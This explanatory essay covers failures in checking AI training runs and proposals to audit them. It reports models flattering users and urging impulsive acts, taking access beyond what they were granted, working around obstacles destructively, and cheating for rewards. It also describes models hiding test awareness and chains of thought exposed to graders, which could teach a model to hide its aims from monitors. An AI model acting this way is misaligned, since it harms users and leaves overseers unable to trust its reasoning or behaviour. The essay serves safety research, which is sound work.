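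### A reward that favoured agreement

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

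The finished model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy. The company also gave it to a few users, who seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but managers weighed this vague unease against the good figures and released the model. OpenAI later described the release as "the wrong call".

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked. The model had been trained partly on users' approval, so a trial that measured their approval was likely to favour it. Perkin-Elmer made a similar mistake with Hubble's mirror when it used the same instrument to guide the polishing and to accept the result. The testers' unease was cruder evidence, but it came from a source other than users' approval.

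OpenAI could have checked the reward directly by using it to score pairs of answers, one frank and one flattering, and seeing which scored higher. The check would have had to cover the combined reward, since the trouble came from how the parts worked together. It would also have required someone to think of flattery as a risk, which OpenAI had already done, having discussed sycophancy for some time.

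OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, and by Sunday wider use had shown that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. Fixing the fault after release was easy because OpenAI still had the previous model, but by then people had already been taking advice from the sycophantic version.

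### Graders that saw the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on what the reasoning says, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good, which makes it worse evidence of the model's intentions. Developers sometimes grade the reasoning steps of models trained to do mathematics, to make the steps sounder. But a developer who wants to use the reasoning as a warning sign has to leave it out of the grading.

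Anthropic failed to keep the model's reasoning hidden from the reward code in part of the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited set of customers in April 2026. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of task attempts during reinforcement learning. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic had already evaluated and released.

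Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's reasoning, mostly near the end of its training.

OpenAI then disclosed that it had made a similar mistake. It found the problem by building a program that detects this kind of grading and running it over past training runs, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI used the affected grader for 1.5% of attempts while training GPT-5.4 Thinking.

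Redwood Research argues that someone who looked at 100 random examples of exactly what the grader received would probably have caught the larger Anthropic error. The arithmetic supports this, and also shows where so small a sample stops working:

| Model | Share of attempts exposed | Chance that 100 random examples include one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 8% | more than 99.9% |
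| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (earlier error) | under 0.01% | under 1% |

The person looking would also need to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. For the rarer errors, Redwood Research suggests an automatic check. A program takes a recorded attempt, changes only the reasoning, and recomputes the reward. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader.

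Once a developer has made this mistake, it can only test the finished model for damage. OpenAI compared the rewards from graders that could see the reasoning with those from graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference. It also measured how well the models' reasoning revealed what they were doing, and this score stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, it reran the training and found that the score was unaffected.

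Redwood Research regards this as moderately strong evidence, enough to remove about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The rest is hard to remove by testing. If the model mentioned a harmful aim in one of every 1,000 affected attempts at GPT-5.4 Thinking's tasks, and the grader marked it down each time, that would be only 15 of every million attempts overall, too few to noticeably change either of OpenAI's measurements. But a very large training run might include enough of them to teach the model not to mention the aim. The reviewer thinks it unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the models learned to leave out something like this.

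Reading a model's reasoning to check whether training has distorted it also relies on the thing being checked. If the model has learned to leave something out, a reader can't tell from the reasoning that anything is missing.

Outsiders have even less evidence. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training, citing how openly the models described their intent to misbehave. The examples came from an older model, o3, and although they may have represented that model fairly, they were poor evidence of how OpenAI was training its later ones.

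These slips may not be isolated. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger thezvi (2026) lists exposing reasoning to grading pressure and training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

### Models that recognise a test

A test should cover the conditions in which a system will be used, which is hard when a model can detect that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of the transcripts from its behavioural testing, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Researchers found this by examining the model's internal workings. The model also appeared to recognise tests more often than Opus 4.6 did.

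A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't always act differently. But if it does, good behaviour in the test transcripts shows only how it acts when it suspects a test. More tests of the same kind wouldn't show how it acts otherwise, just as more laboratory tests wouldn't have revealed the road emissions of Volkswagen's diesel cars, which detected the tests and ran cleaner during them.

Anthropic saw the most concerning behaviour from early versions of Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model for complicated work, not during its evaluations. The model sometimes took more access than it had been given, or worked around obstacles destructively. Ordinary use is a good test because nothing unusual marks it as a test, but the behaviour then happens on real systems.

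### When the final test worked

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

This is good evidence for testing finished models. A developer would find it very hard to tell from training data or reward code whether a model will exceed its authority when a task gets difficult. A failed test is also stronger evidence than a passed one. A model that recognises tests can choose to behave well in them, so if it misbehaves anyway, the developer has good reason to take the result seriously.

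Records of training are often harder to interpret. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes cheated to obtain rewards, in ways loosely like its later misbehaviour. This raised some concern, but it was unclear how the cheating would carry over to real use, and Anthropic did not know how risky the model was when it first let staff use it. Checking the training directly gave a warning, but Anthropic understood what it meant only after seeing the model's later behaviour.

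When a model fails a test, the developer has to repair it, and the easiest way is to train it until it passes. This can remove the fault or only teach the model to pass the test. A crew flushing a pipe has a similar problem if it examines screens until one comes out clean, but its repeated checks don't make a dirty pipe more likely to produce a clean screen.

Anthropic tries to avoid this by keeping its monitoring, evaluations and training examples separate. When monitoring reveals a problem, engineers build a small evaluation that reproduces it and use that to develop a remedy. The training examples for the remedy come from a third source, and the company doesn't train the model against its main audits and monitoring. For Mythos Preview, it added training tasks that penalised taking extra access, and designed them to be unlike its evaluations. This separation makes an improvement in the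 evaluations more likely to be real, but each time the company acts on what its monitoring finds, the monitoring becomes slightly less independent of the training.

### Proposals for checking the run itself

Developers already check some of the training process. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses tasks and scoring programs, together called *environments*. Before training, Anthropic checks these for rewards that contradict the instructions or that a model could obtain by cheating. It has found and fixed many faults this way, but it hasn't measured how many these checks miss, and it knows that some faulty environments got through. A separate search for environments that might reward a model for seeking power found none that scored highly.

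Some safety researchers want outsiders to assess training runs as well. The least intrusive way is to test checkpoints from different stages of the run. A model may reason openly about how to please its grader when the idea is new to it, and later do so without writing the reasoning down. In that case, a checkpoint from the middle of the run would reveal more than the finished model.

With more access, the assessors could inspect the training examples, rewards and recorded attempts. They could also review the developer's decisions, including what warning signs staff saw and how staff responded. If staff repeatedly responded to alarming reasoning by training the model on more pleasant reasoning, the finished model would look fine, and only the record of those decisions would show why.

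*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader system, in which independent auditors verify the safety and security claims of the companies with the most capable models. The auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. They might review training processes and records of its computing use, and interview staff.

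The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, which gives auditors more access and relies less on trusting the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

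An audit, like any other test, also goes out of date when something changes afterwards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. For example, if an auditor finds that graders cannot see a model's reasoning, that finding should lapse when an engineer rewrites the grading code.

Auditing a single run may not be enough, because developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones. Redwood Research warns that a model whose reasoning has become less revealing could pass that trait on to its successors. An audit of the whole supply chain would trace a model's training material back to the datasets, contractors and earlier models it came from.

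In September 2026 OpenAI called for safety cases before training continues. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. Requiring one during training would create something like the hold points in nuclear construction. But a safety case is only as reliable as its evidence. The 1980 evaluation of the pipe lining at Comanche Peak was also a reasoned argument, but it had serious gaps.

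### Objections to checking the run

Direct checks take time that developers would rather spend on the next model. In an appendix that its author calls wild speculation, Redwood Research estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken one person a few hours, and that building a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of weeks' work. Even if the work took ten times as long, it would cost little compared with training a leading model. Outside assessors would cost more, but they could work during training and so need not delay the release.

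Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A company can keep its training data on its own computers while a reviewer searches it, but the reviewer will still remember a clever training method that fits in two sentences. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers under strict terms. Reviewers could also start with old training runs, whose secrets are less valuable.

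Secrecy also hurts the developer, because outsiders have less reason to believe its claims. Redwood Research found OpenAI's analysis of its grading error very reasonable for a reader who assumes the best of the company, but "absolutely not convincing" for one who suspects it of choosing its evidence. OpenAI did add answers to the reviewers' most important questions before publishing.

Another fair objection is that researchers have no agreed list of signs in a training run that predict a dangerous model, whereas a pipe inspector knows what rust looks like. Researchers also don't know how much repeated correction of a model is too much. These gaps are a good reason to doubt that an assessor could certify a run as safe, but a weaker reason not to check whether the run followed its plan. For example, if a grader is not supposed to see the model's reasoning, an assessor can check what the grader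 received without any theory of why models misbehave.

A deeper objection is that only the finished model's behaviour matters. If a checkpoint halfway through training was rude and the released model is polite, the rudeness did no harm. The hardware experiments support this view, since most of the faulty servers produced models as good as the healthy server's.

This is right for any property that a test can easily bring out, such as rudeness. It is less convincing for one that the model hides, or that appears only in situations nobody thought to test. In those cases the developer can learn things from the run that it can't learn from the finished model, but only if it kept the checkpoints and records. Saving them is worthwhile even for a developer that expects never to need them, because a later test may leave it with a question it can answer only from the records. OpenAI, for example, could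 scan its past runs for grading errors because it had kept records of them.
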